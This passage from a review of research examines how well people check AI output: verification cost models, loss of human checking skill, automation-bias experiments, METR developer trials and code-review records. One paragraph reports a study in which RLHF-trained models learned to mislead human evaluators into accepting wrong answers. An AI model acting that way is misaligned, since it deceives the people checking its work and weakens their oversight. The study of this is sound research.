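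Liang accepts that a person can state a goal and leave every decision to the agent if the goal is complete and machine-checkable, as in some chip design problems. But many goals only look complete. Someone who asks for an app that earns $100,000 a year may object to one that is legally dubious or collapses after six months, and may not think to rule these out until she sees the app.

Liang acknowledges that the link between effort and task size is "assumed into the model". A constant share of decisions is new, and each new decision takes a fixed amount of effort to explain, so total effort is proportional to task size. Liang also makes the more surprising claim that effort either grows in proportion to task size or doesn't grow at all, which would rule out the earlier example in which checking time grew with the square root of task length. Liang considers this the prediction most likely to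 be wrong. If an agent learned during a task, so that the chance of needing an explanation was 1 at the first decision, 1/2 at the second and 1/3 at the third, it would need about 7.5 explanations in 1,000 decisions and only 8.2 in 2,000.

Another of Liang's arguments concerns how often a person must check an agent's work. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 100 steps without a mistake only 37% of the time. To have at least an 80% chance that all the work since the last check is right, the user has to check every 22 steps, so longer tasks need more checks with this agent. With an agent that gets 99.9% of steps right, the user can wait 223 steps. A 1,000-step task then needs four interruptions, as many as a 100-step task needed with the older agent. If tasks grow only as fast as agents become reliable, the number of interruptions per task needn't grow. But each check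 covers ten times as much work, so the user saves effort only if they don't have to read all of it.

### Why a better checker can leave people less prepared

Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, study an organization that has an automatic checker and needs people to take over when it fails. In their illustration, the checker is unavailable 20% of the time, and an interruption lasts about eight periods on average. (A period has no fixed length.) People lose 15% of their checking skill each period unless they practise or train. Practice slows the work because people do by hand what AI could do faster.

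The model adds up three sources of evidence about whether an output is wrong: basic evidence that anyone would have, the skill of trained people, and the automatic checker. The chance of detecting an error is

detection rate = Φ(√(basic evidence + human skill + checker) − 1.645)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a score into a probability, and 1.645 is the value that keeps false alarms at 5%. The organization then chooses how much skill to maintain so that the cost of practice, training and missed errors is as low as possible. The next table compares the choice it makes with a weak checker and with a strong one, after the checker has worked without a break for a long time.

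| | Weak checker | Strong checker |
|---|---|---|
| Basic evidence | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Human skill the organization keeps | 5.12 | 0.48 |
| Evidence from the checker | 2.25 | 16 |
| Detection while the checker works | 86.8% | 99.3% |
| Detection when it first fails | 75.0% | 21.5% |
| Detection ten periods later | 77.8% | 71.5% |

With the strong checker, the organization catches nearly all errors until the checker fails, and then misses almost four out of five. It keeps so little skill because skill adds hardly anything while the checker works. Adding one unit of skill to untrained staff raises detection from 47.5% to 58.9% with the weak checker, but only from 99.1% to 99.4% with the strong one. The organization therefore gives up routine practice and keeps only a little training.

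This isn't a mistake within the model, since the organization foresees the loss of skill and bears the full cost of every missed error. Over the long run, it misses 8.8% of errors with the strong checker and 15.0% with the weak one. During interruptions, though, it misses 41.3% with the strong checker and 23.0% with the weak one. A hospital or a power company might well prefer the weak checker for this reason. It could also keep the strong checker and require its staff to be able to detect at least half of all errors unaided at any time, which would raise its costs by about 15%.

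An organization that bears only part of the harm keeps even less skill. With a medium-strength checker, the detection rate at the start of an interruption is 50% if the organization bears all of the harm and 23% if it bears 30% of it. This is the incentive problem that Catalini and colleagues describe, applied to training rather than individual checks.

The recovery to 71.5% assumes that training begins at once and takes effect in the next period. Training a competent checker usually takes longer, so Gan and Gan calculate how much skill an organization must already have when the checker fails. If it needs skill *K*, keeps a fraction *q* of its skill each period, and new training takes *L* periods to work, it needs a starting stock of

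*K* / *q*^(*L* − 1)

Suppose an organization needs a skill level of 1, loses 10% of its skill each period and has to wait four periods for new training to help. If it starts with exactly 1, it falls short in each of the next three periods, with 0.90, 0.81 and then 0.73. To avoid this, it has to start with 1/0.9³, or about 1.37. If training took twelve periods, it would have to start with about 3.2. It can start with less if some trainees are already partway through, or if staff regain skill by checking by hand during the interruption.

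This calculation depends only on how fast skill fades and how long training takes. The claim that a better checker reduces skill also requires that human and automatic checks provide independent evidence, and that each become less useful as the other improves. Gan and Gan show that the second condition can fail when the checker is weak and the organization tolerates very few false alarms. Some tools may also make expertise more valuable, for example by producing warnings that only an expert can interpret. The model also assumes that people notice when the checker has failed. Doctors' unaided detection in colonoscopies fell after they began using AI, as the model would predict, but the data don't isolate the cause.

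### If AI becomes good at checking

In the models of Catalini and colleagues, Gan and Liang, limited human checking does less harm if people can check faster or if machines can reliably do more of the checking. Cunningham thinks the second is plausible. He argues that language models are becoming better referees as well as better authors, and "may be relatively better referees than they are authors". He is comparing abilities rather than rates of improvement, and he offers no measurements showing that models improve faster at checking than at writing. If they did, the cost of checking could fall at least as quickly as the cost of producing work.

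Cunningham agrees with Catalini and colleagues that cheap production is worth little without cheap checking, but they disagree about whether the price of a reliable check will fall. He sketches a model in which someone has several ideas of unknown value and pays to find out what each is worth. If the values are spread evenly between $0 and $100 and each check costs $12.50, having ten ideas instead of one raises the expected gain from $37.50 to about $50. If each check costs 50 cents, the expected gain rises from $49.50 to about $87.

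Catalini and colleagues allow for AI that checks AI. In their model, the cost of this checking falls towards zero as computing power grows, which appears to close the measurability gap. They still expect harm because they assume that a model checking a similar model shares its blind spots. They describe the resulting penalty as much greater than one but don't estimate it. Models often make the same mistakes, so some penalty is likely, but its size determines whether AI checking closes the gap or only appears to.

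Cheaper checking would affect the other arguments differently. In Gan's formula, it raises *m*, and the pressure on reviewers disappears if *m* reaches 1. In Liang's model, it reduces the work of checking and correcting, but people still have to explain what they want. Cheaper checking also weakens the incentive to skip checks, but doesn't remove it. If the $40 check cost $4, the firm would pay for the check once it bore 2.7% of the losses, instead of 27%.

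Gan and Gan's result, however, gets stronger as AI gets better at checking, because organizations then have less reason to keep people who can manage without AI. If Cunningham is right to be optimistic about AI referees, the problem of maintaining human reserves therefore becomes more serious, unless a second, independent checker is available or the work can safely wait until the first is available again.

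The next table lists observations that would count against each of the main claims.

| Claim | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| Agents outrun affordable checking (Catalini and colleagues) | The cost of a check, at the same detection rate, falls as fast as the cost of the work |
| More drafts mean a smaller share checked (Gan) | Volume rises, but busy reviewers cover the same share because each draft takes less of their time |
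| Less junior work means weaker evaluators later (Gan) | People who trained with AI catch as many errors, once senior, as earlier cohorts did |
| Human effort is proportional to task size (Liang) | With the same agent and equally new work, tasks ten times as large take clearly less than ten times the effort |
| A better checker weakens unaided skill (Gan and Gan) | Staff who use the checker for a long time detect as many errors without it as before |

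Companies could gather evidence on the first, second and fourth claims by recording the size of each task and how long people spend instructing the model and checking and correcting its work. Gathering evidence on the third would take decades.

For the last, Gan and Gan propose giving a checking tool to teams in random order and testing them regularly without it, on work that contains planted errors. The tests would have to be large, because with 100 faulty and 100 correct cases the standard error of the skill estimate is about 0.8 in the units of the table above, while they would expect an organization with the middling checker to lose only 0.37 in one period.

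## Experiments on whether people catch AI errors

The calculations so far used a fixed detection rate, usually 80%. Experiments can show what changes it. Researchers give people a task and some AI advice, make sure some of it is wrong, and compare people's answers with the ground truth, an independent record of the correct answers. They can also vary the quality of the advice to test whether people check less when the AI is better.

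### Less checking with a better AI

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua describes an experiment in which 181 professional recruiters each judged 44 job applications. He built the applications from the records of people who had taken an international mathematics test, so he knew how good each candidate was at mathematics. The recruiters had to choose whom to interview based only on mathematical ability, and could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

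Participants were randomly assigned to get no AI advice or advice that was right about 75%, 85% or more than 99% of the time, and the instructions told them which. They practised on the first twelve applications, with feedback after each one, and then judged 32 more without feedback. The table covers those 32.

| | No AI | 75% AI | 85% AI | Near-perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time per application | 20 seconds | 30 seconds | 19 seconds | 19 seconds |
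| Correct decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |

Recruiters with the 75% AI spent about 11 seconds longer on each application than those with the 85% AI, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. Recruiters with the 85% AI took about as long as those with no AI. The weaker AI therefore made recruiters take longer, perhaps because they had to weigh its advice as well as read the application.

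The evidence on accuracy is much weaker. The two groups' shares of correct decisions differ by one percentage point, well within chance. Dell'Acqua's claim that recruiters did better with the weaker AI relies on a second measure, which combines each decision with the recruiter's stated confidence on a ten-point scale. On that measure, the weaker AI's group leads by about 0.2 points, which is borderline statistically significant. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, doubts that the accuracy result would replicate, but is more optimistic about the result on time. He also points out that, besides giving different percentages, the instructions said the better AI performed "very well" and the weaker one "well", so nobody can tell whether the recruiters responded to the percentage or the description.

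Collins's main objection is that the 85%-accurate AI would have done better alone. Recruiters who used it were only about 74% accurate because they rejected so much correct advice. Even those with the near-perfect AI rejected about 15% of its recommendations, although they had been told it was almost never wrong. Recruiters with the two better AIs lost more accuracy by relying on them too little than by relying on them too much, though people often cite this experiment as evidence of overreliance.

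Dell'Acqua also models why people check less when the AI is better. The AI gives each candidate a score between 0 and 1, and the recruiter uses it to work out how likely the candidate is to be good. She can also check, which always reveals the truth but lowers her payoff by *C*, where a right decision is worth 1. She checks only if the probability that the candidate is good lies between *C* and 1 − *C*. Outside that range, the risk of error from following the AI is smaller than *C*. A better AI gives clearer scores, so more candidates fall outside the range.

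If half of the candidates are good, his equations lead to

share checked = *s*^*a* − (1 − *s*)^*a*

share of decisions wrong = (1 − *s*)^*a*

where *a* is the AI's precision and *s* is the score above which the recruiter stops checking. That score satisfies (*s*/(1 − *s*))^(*a* − 1) = (1 − *C*)/*C*. An AI that is right 75% of the time on its own has a precision of 2, and one that is right 85% of the time has a precision of about 2.74. The next table applies the model to these two.

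| Cost of a check | Checked, 75% AI | Checked, 85% AI | Wrong decisions, 75% AI | Wrong decisions, 85% AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 80% | 49% | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| 0.2 | 60% | 32% | 4.0% | 4.1% |
| 0.3 | 40% | 20% | 9.0% | 7.1% |

In every row, the recruiter checks far less with the better AI. Her final accuracy falls if checking takes little effort, stays about the same in the middle row, and rises if checking takes a lot of effort. The middle row resembles the experiment, where recruiters with the better AI spent less time per application but made about the same share of correct decisions. A large enough improvement in the AI raises her accuracy in every case. With the effort of checking set at 0.2, a recruiter whose AI is right 97% of the time checks only 5% of candidates and gets 1.2% of her decisions wrong.

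This recruiter isn't careless when she saves effort where the AI is probably right, because she knows how often it is right. Real users may not know this, and the model also assumes that checks catch every error.

### Rare errors

At least 15% of the advice was wrong in the two main versions of the recruiter experiment. Good models may make far fewer mistakes at many tasks, and research on visual search suggests that people are worse at finding things that rarely appear. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people looked for tools in cluttered images, a task similar to screening baggage. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

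People who rarely find errors learn to stop looking sooner. They also see too few to learn to recognize them. If nobody tells them about the errors they missed, they have no reason to slow down. Attention also fades during long, uneventful work.

If people missed AI errors at the same rates, 16 of the 100 errors in 1,000 outputs would get past the checker at a 10% error rate, and three of the 10 errors would at a 1% error rate. Undetected errors would therefore fall about fivefold when the model's errors fall tenfold, whereas with a fixed detection rate they would also fall tenfold. It is uncertain whether the same percentages apply to reading a report, because an observer can recognise a hammer at once, while a false revenue figure looks like a true one until someone looks it up.

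Psychologists divide automation bias into errors of commission, where a person follows wrong advice from an automated aid, and errors of omission, where a person misses a problem because the aid didn't flag it. Experiments with language models have mostly tested errors of commission, because a researcher can easily plant a wrong answer and count how many people repeat it.

### Following wrong answers

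Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, planted wrong answers in three experiments with 1,372 people. They used seven short puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In a famous puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents.

People could consult an assistant based on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, as much as they liked while working on the puzzles. Hidden instructions made it give the correct answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others, with a short explanation each time.

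The first experiment took place in a laboratory with 359 people, and those who had the assistant consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 93% of its correct answers and 80% of its wrong ones. They therefore detected at most 20% of its wrong answers. The table gives the share of puzzles that people solved in the first and third experiments, whether or not they consulted the assistant.

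| | No assistant | Assistant correct | Assistant wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third experiment, ordinary conditions | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third experiment, with bonuses and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

The 80% figure overstates the harm of the advice. People without the assistant got 54% of the puzzles wrong, and many presumably fell for the same tempting answer. People with access to an assistant that gave wrong answers got 69% wrong. The bad advice added about 14 percentage points of errors, or about 27 points if all of the extra errors came from the puzzles on which people consulted it.

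The assistant's correct answers helped more than its wrong ones hurt. If people relied on it equally whatever its error rate, access to it would improve their results unless it was wrong on more than about 64% of the puzzles. A user who solves fewer than half of such puzzles alone is better off with a flawed assistant than with none. An expert who would solve nearly all of them alone has much more to lose from following it.

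People with the assistant also reported higher confidence, averaging 77 out of 100 compared with 65 for people without it, even though the assistant was wrong about half of the time. In the third experiment, where people rated each answer separately, they were about as confident when the assistant was wrong as when it was right, so they could not rely on low confidence to identify which answers to check again.

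Time pressure made people worse at the puzzles but not noticeably more likely to follow the assistant's wrong answers. In the second experiment, with 485 people, a limit of 30 seconds per puzzle cut unaided accuracy from 47% to 33%. People who consulted the assistant followed its wrong answers 72% of the time under the limit and 75% with no limit. Trust made more difference than time pressure, since people in the first experiment who said they trusted AI more were more likely to follow wrong answers. People who did well on a short intelligence test were less likely to.

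Shaw and Nave call this behaviour "cognitive surrender", meaning the adoption of an AI's answer without evaluating it. Wharton Executive Education (2026) presents their broader theory that AI is a third mode of thought, which influences decisions as much as intuition and deliberation do. The experiments support the narrower claim that people often submit the assistant's wrong answer. They are weaker evidence that people stopped thinking, because someone who arrived at 10 cents on her own and then saw the assistant agree would count as having followed it.

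Professionals also follow wrong advice. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025), 44 physicians trained in using AI worked through six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. Half of them received advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases. Their diagnostic accuracy averaged 73%, compared with 85% for those who received advice without errors, so their training did not fully protect them. Because both groups had AI advice, the gap combines the harm from bad advice with the benefit of good advice, and doesn't show how the physicians would have done alone.

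An earlier experiment did include people who worked without AI. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which management consultants worked on a business problem chosen to be beyond GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. Consultants who used the model were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the correct solution than those who didn't. A current model might well solve that problem, in which case using it would help, so the experiment is little help in predicting which tasks models are bad at now. It is still evidence that skilled people can lose accuracy when they can't tell which tasks those are.

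Training can also make a model's errors harder to catch. Developers often train models on human ratings, which rewards answers that people approve of. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) gave people a few minutes to judge each answer from models before and after such training. After the training, the share of wrong answers that people accepted as correct was 24 percentage points higher on questions about long texts and 18 points higher on programming problems, while the models were no better at the tasks. The models were small, and a stronger model gives fewer wrong answers. But the result shows that the detection rate depends on the model as well as the checker, so a rate measured with one model may not hold for its successor.

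### Whether checking cancels the time saved

Answers in the puzzle experiments took seconds to read, but a programmer may have to study a long piece of code before deciding whether to use it. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI still saves time in such work.

METR, which ran the trial, paid 16 developers $150 an hour to do 246 tasks on large software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The developers listed the tasks first, then METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. When AI was allowed, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

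The developers expected AI to reduce their time by 24%, and specialists in economics and machine learning predicted even larger savings. Tasks instead took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with an interval of 2% to 39%. Afterwards, the developers still estimated that AI had reduced their time by 20%.

Checking explains only part of the extra time. METR found from screen recordings that developers spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output, or about 11 of the 119 minutes. If they had skipped this and nothing had gone wrong, the task would still have taken 108 minutes. The 9% excludes ordinary testing and debugging, some of which would count as checking under a broader definition. Developers spent another 4% of their time waiting for the AI, and more time writing prompts. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, so much of the prompting and reading produced nothing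 they kept.

The result applies to a setting where AI had unusually little to offer. The developers knew their code better than any model did, the projects were large, and reviewers held contributions to high standards. Becker and colleagues warned that the slowdown might not occur in smaller or less familiar projects, or with later models.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 to find out. In February 2026, it reported results for 57 developers and more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026).

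| | Change in time when AI was allowed | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, ten returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Neither new result is clearly different from zero, but METR thinks both probably understate the time AI saves. More developers than before refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks they didn't want to do without it. One said he avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty hours without. Leaving out the tasks on which AI saves the most time makes it look less useful.

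Other problems make the results hard to interpret in either direction. METR had cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably also discouraged people from taking part. Some developers worked on something else while an agent ran and couldn't say how long the original task had taken. Some wrote more tests or documentation in one condition than in the other, so the finished work wasn't always comparable.

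In its progress report for the same month, METR (2026) says the new data suggest that recent models "cause material acceleration" for developers. In its full account of the trial, METR is more cautious and calls the data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase. The slowdown of early 2025 is therefore no longer a good guide to how AI affects experienced developers' time. The second trial measured only how long whole tasks took, so it doesn't show how much of that time developers now spend checking.

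The first trial also found that people misjudged how AI affected their own speed, and that finding has held up better. The developers had done dozens of hours of work with and without AI and were still wrong about whether it made them faster or slower. If people can't tell whether a tool saves them time, they may be equally wrong about how long they spend checking its output.

### Remedies

Shaw and Nave's third experiment, with 450 people, tested whether motivation helps people catch the assistant's errors. One group earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for every correct answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. On the puzzles where they consulted the assistant, they rejected 42% of its wrong answers, compared with 20% for the other group. They also followed slightly more of its correct answers, 92% compared with 88%, so they were better at telling right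 answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious.

The bonuses and feedback also made people better at the puzzles in general, raising their accuracy without the assistant from 42% to 64%. People in this group still did much worse with a wrong assistant than with none. The experiment can't separate the effect of the bonuses from that of the feedback.

The bonuses were cheap, but feedback is hard to give at work because someone must already know the right answer. When the assistant from the first section passes a false claim, she may hear about it weeks later or never. An employer could mix a few outputs with known errors into the ordinary work and tell checkers afterwards which they missed. This would give them feedback and make errors less rare, but it would take some of their time, and the employer would have to make sure that none of the planted errors reached a client.

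People in these experiments followed most of the assistant's wrong answers, even though each came with an explanation they could have checked for flaws. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2021) compared explanations with a display of the AI's confidence. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct, and people and the AI together did no better than with the confidence display. An explanation helps a checker only if it is easier to verify than the answer, as a link to the right page of an annual report is. A fluent paragraph of reasoning is often no easier to verify than the answer it supports.

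A confidence display takes the user almost no time to read, but its usefulness depends on how accurate the AI's confidence estimates are. If a model's confidence is as high for wrong answers as for right ones, the display will draw people's attention away from the errors.

Another approach is to make people answer before they see the AI's answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this and two other designs meant to keep people from accepting the AI's suggestion too quickly, such as making them wait for it. Together, the three designs reduced overreliance more than explanations did. But people disliked the designs that worked best, and those who enjoy effortful thinking benefited most. Answering first also takes about as long as doing the task without AI, so it suits a doctor reading a scan better than someone who wants a four-page briefing written.

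Highlighting possible errors requires less effort from users than answering first. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors* describes a field experiment at the consulting firm Accenture, where professional researchers reviewed model-written text with a tool that marked possible errors and omissions. The marks increased accuracy without significantly lengthening the task, a better combination than answering first can offer. Highlighting is also one of the few remedies aimed at omissions as well as false statements. But if people take the marks as a complete list, they may read the unmarked parts less carefully, and the tool will then cause the errors of omission it was meant to prevent.

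Dell'Acqua suggests that companies may want AI tools designed to keep people engaged, even if this makes the tools somewhat less accurate. Collins proposes keeping the good AI and describing it more modestly, which would solve the problem if the wording of the instructions caused the recruiters to relax. The recruiter experiment alone doesn't justify adopting a deliberately worse model, because its main result on accuracy is so uncertain. For simple predictions such as the recruiters', Collins would leave people out altogether.

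People also need to know enough to recognise a mistake. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, had 52 mostly junior programmers learn an unfamiliar software library, half of them with an AI assistant. Those with the assistant finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance. On a quiz shortly afterwards, they averaged 50%, compared with 67% for the others. The gap was largest on questions about debugging, or finding out why code is wrong, which is the skill people most need when they check a model's code.

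Programmers who asked the assistant conceptual questions or requested explanations tended to score much higher on the quiz than those who had it write the code. They chose their own approach, so the more capable programmers may simply have asked better questions. Still, the result gives some support to the idea behind the "missing junior loop", that people who delegate beginners' work learn less from it. The quiz measured learning from a single session, so it doesn't show whether the programmers would catch up later.

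### From one session to months of use

Most of these experiments lasted an hour or two and exposed people to many more errors than a good model would make. The assistant in the puzzle experiments was wrong about half the time, and the recruiters' AIs were wrong 15% or 25% of the time. Researchers have a practical reason for using such high error rates. To measure a detection rate of 80% to within ten percentage points, they need to show people about 60 errors. If half the outputs are wrong, that takes 120 outputs. If 1% are wrong, it takes about 6,000, which would take 1,000 hours to check at ten minutes each.

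Longer use could make people better or worse at checking. People who work with a model for months learn where it tends to fail, and in Shaw and Nave's experiment even a few rounds of feedback were associated with much better judgment. They can also look things up, which the puzzle experiments discouraged, and they have more than 20 cents at stake. But they may also see hundreds of correct answers in a row and check less carefully. In the first half of the scored task, the recruiters with the 75% AI spent about 12 seconds more per application than those without AI, but in the second half they spent only 8 seconds more. Their accuracy didn't suffer within that hour, but the experiment can't show what would happen over a month.

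Stronger models also make different mistakes. Each puzzle had one tempting wrong answer, and anyone could confirm the right one with a little arithmetic. In a long report by a current model, the error may be a missing fact or a wrong assumption on which several correct calculations depend. Few people could find such an error just by thinking harder, so the bonuses and interface changes that worked on puzzles may help much less with these reports.

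Comparing people with and without AI over months is also becoming harder, because developers in METR's research increasingly refused to work without it. Comparing ways of checking is more practical, since everyone can keep using AI. A company could plant the same errors in the ordinary work of two teams that check differently, and repeat the test whenever it adopts a new model.

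## Workplace records and surveys of checking

Companies keep records that cover much longer periods than any experiment. Software teams log who wrote each change to a program and who reviewed it, and coding tools log every time a user approves, interrupts or corrects an agent. These logs rarely include whether the work was correct, so researchers can use them to measure how much people check but not what share of the errors people catch. The logs also cover little besides software. Surveys cover other occupations, but they depend on what people remember and are willing to admit.

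### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized company that sells customer-support software. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double engineers' productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues can inspect before someone merges it into the shared code. The records cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

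The company reached its goal in the tenth month. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. By then the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI. The median pull request also grew from 35 to 61 lines, so developers didn't raise the count by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. The main estimate is that AI use raised a developer's output about 1.5-fold by the end of the period, though some stricter methods give much smaller effects. The company paid for AI tools without any limit per person, so He and colleagues regard their results as an upper bound on what other companies should expect.

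The number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold, partly because more developers were active. The number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, so the average reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests as before. Senior engineers, who might have taken on more of the reviewing, were also writing more code with AI, and managers' output rose the most.

The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. The share reviewed by an AI rose from about 19% to 84%. The next table applies the human shares to the growth in volume, starting from 100 pull requests. The figures are approximate.

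| | Before the goal | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No human review | 11 | 99 |
| Human approval without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| Human review with a comment | 39 | 65 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

People commented on about two thirds more changes than before, but the number of changes that no person reviewed rose ninefold. Gan's model predicts this pattern when reviewers are already reviewing as much as they can. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Some of those approvals may have followed a careful reading, but the log doesn't distinguish them from approvals that took five seconds.

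When people did review AI-written changes, they seem to have found them harder to review. A study by He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. After June 2025, AI-labelled pull requests took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to a merge and drew about 9% more human comments, but went through no more rounds of revision. The 20% is elapsed time, which includes nights, meetings and waiting, so it doesn't show how long reviewers spent on the reviews.

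Proper review also got slower. Among merged changes that received a human comment, the slowest tenth took at least 63 hours from start to finish before the surge, at least 114 hours at the peak and about 73 in 2026. The figure for all merged changes recovered more fully because a growing share of them skipped proper review. Reviewers did not get faster, and the company kept up with its developers mostly by giving fewer of their changes a proper review.

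### What the revert rate can prove

At this company, the share of pull requests that were reverts declined slightly. Reverts undo an earlier change, often because it broke something, and counting them is a common way to check whether quality has fallen.

That is evidence, because if human reviewers had been catching many serious faults that nobody else would have caught, reverts should have climbed when the share of changes with a human comment nearly halved. Perhaps the models made fewer such faults, the AI reviewers caught them, or the earlier human reviews had never caught many. The records give no reason to prefer one of these explanations, but the explanations have very different implications for a company thinking of cutting back on review.

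A revert also requires somebody to notice the fault while undoing the change is still practical. Security holes and code that is hard to maintain can go unnoticed for years. A team that does notice a fault may repair it instead of reverting the change. At the usage levels of April 2026, AI raised the number of bug-fix pull requests per developer 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for pull requests of all kinds. Because He and colleagues had no access to the company's list of reported bugs, they can't tell whether developers were fixing old faults they had put off or new ones.

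Bug fixes soon after a change are an indirect sign that it needed repair. In the week after an AI-labelled change, its author was 5.3 percentage points more likely than after other changes to open a bug fix in the same part of the company's code. But the author was also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature there, so developers who used AI were simply busier. This makes it less likely that AI-labelled changes led to many hasty repairs. The test would miss repairs by colleagues, though, and it can't link a fix to the lines that needed fixing.

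The number of problems can also grow while the revert rate stays flat. Reverts per developer rose about 1.4-fold and the number of active developers grew by about half, so the company had roughly twice as many reverts. The number of changes tripled, so undetected errors would have tripled too if each change was only as safe as before. The revert rate is good evidence that quality didn't collapse, but weak evidence of whether undetected errors grew.

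### From written code to released software

If checking limits how much finished work people can deliver, AI should increase output more at early steps, such as writing code, than at later ones, such as releasing a product. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) tested this with data on more than 100,000 developers who use GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. The study matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active a year earlier, before the newer tools were widespread, and compared how their output changed over about 30 weeks.

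The table covers three generations of tools. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types, interactive agents write code alongside the developer, and autonomous agents complete a task on their own. The last column adds up the effects of all three.

| | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | All three combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | +741% | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | +36% | +109% | 2.8 times |
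| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | 2.5 times |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | 1.3 times |

Taken at face value, these figures mean that each release now involves about 13 times as many lines of new or changed code and nearly twice as many pull requests. The ratios are rough, because the figures are averages of individual percentage changes and the release figures cover only developers who had released software before. But they give an idea of how much more material there is to check before signing off on a release.

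Demirer and colleagues attribute the drop-off to human bottlenecks such as review. They fitted an economic model to the autocomplete figures and found an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. This measures how easily one input can replace another, and a value so far below 1 means that extra code is of little use without extra human work. They inferred the bottleneck from the pattern rather than measuring review time, and they describe their model as highly stylized. Part of the gap at the level of lines probably exists because AI writes longer code for the same purpose, but that can't explain the gap between pull requests and releases.

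A shortage of customers may also limit developers, and faster checking wouldn't fix that. Demirer and colleagues found more new applications in several large app marketplaces, but no increase in how much people used new applications in their first three months.

The company that doubled its merged pull requests avoided a bottleneck at the review stage by letting many changes through without a human review, so its higher output need not contradict this study. He and colleagues had no release records either, so nobody outside the company knows whether its customers received twice as much useful software.

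Review also takes time from the developer who wrote the code. *Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026) cites a 2024 paper by Frömmgen and colleagues at Google, who found that an average change needs about 60 minutes of its author's active attention between the request for review and the final submission. At that rate, a developer who went from 21 changes a month to 44 would spend 44 hours a month on this work, more than a quarter of a full-time job. Google's figure predates most of the agents in this section, and AI can now answer some reviewers' comments, so the time per change at another company could be well below 60 minutes. It would have to fall by about half to keep the developer's monthly total from growing.

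### What developers reject

Much of the checking happens before a colleague sees the code, while the developer is still working with the agent. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 18,000 sessions with coding agents from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. Of the code the agents wrote, 59% ended up in the developers' saved work. Developers deleted most of the rest, and the agents rewrote some of it.

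In sessions with Claude Code, the most common agent in the data, users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns. In another 46%, they let it finish and then corrected it, rejected its work or reported a failure. The agent stopped to ask a clarifying question in about 3% of turns. A language model sorted these responses into categories, and the researchers compared a sample of its judgments with those of human experts.

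These figures show that developers steer their agents a lot, but they don't measure the share of faults developers catch. A developer may delete good code because she has changed her mind, and nobody counted the faults that users failed to mention. The two releases of the data don't establish a trend either. In the first, which Bhati quotes and which covers about 6,000 sessions, 44% of the code survived and users objected in 44% of turns. Both figures are higher in the newer release. Better agents might explain why more code survived, but they wouldn't obviously lead to more objections, and the newer release also includes many more sessions and projects.

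Baumann and colleagues use "vibe coding" to describe sessions in which the agent wrote more than 99% of the code that the developer saved. The share of such sessions rose from under 20% in February 2026 to over 50% in recent months. Developers kept 65% of the agent's code in these sessions, compared with 56% when they wrote some of the code themselves. Baumann and colleagues note that the agent's work may have been better, or the developers may have looked at it less closely.

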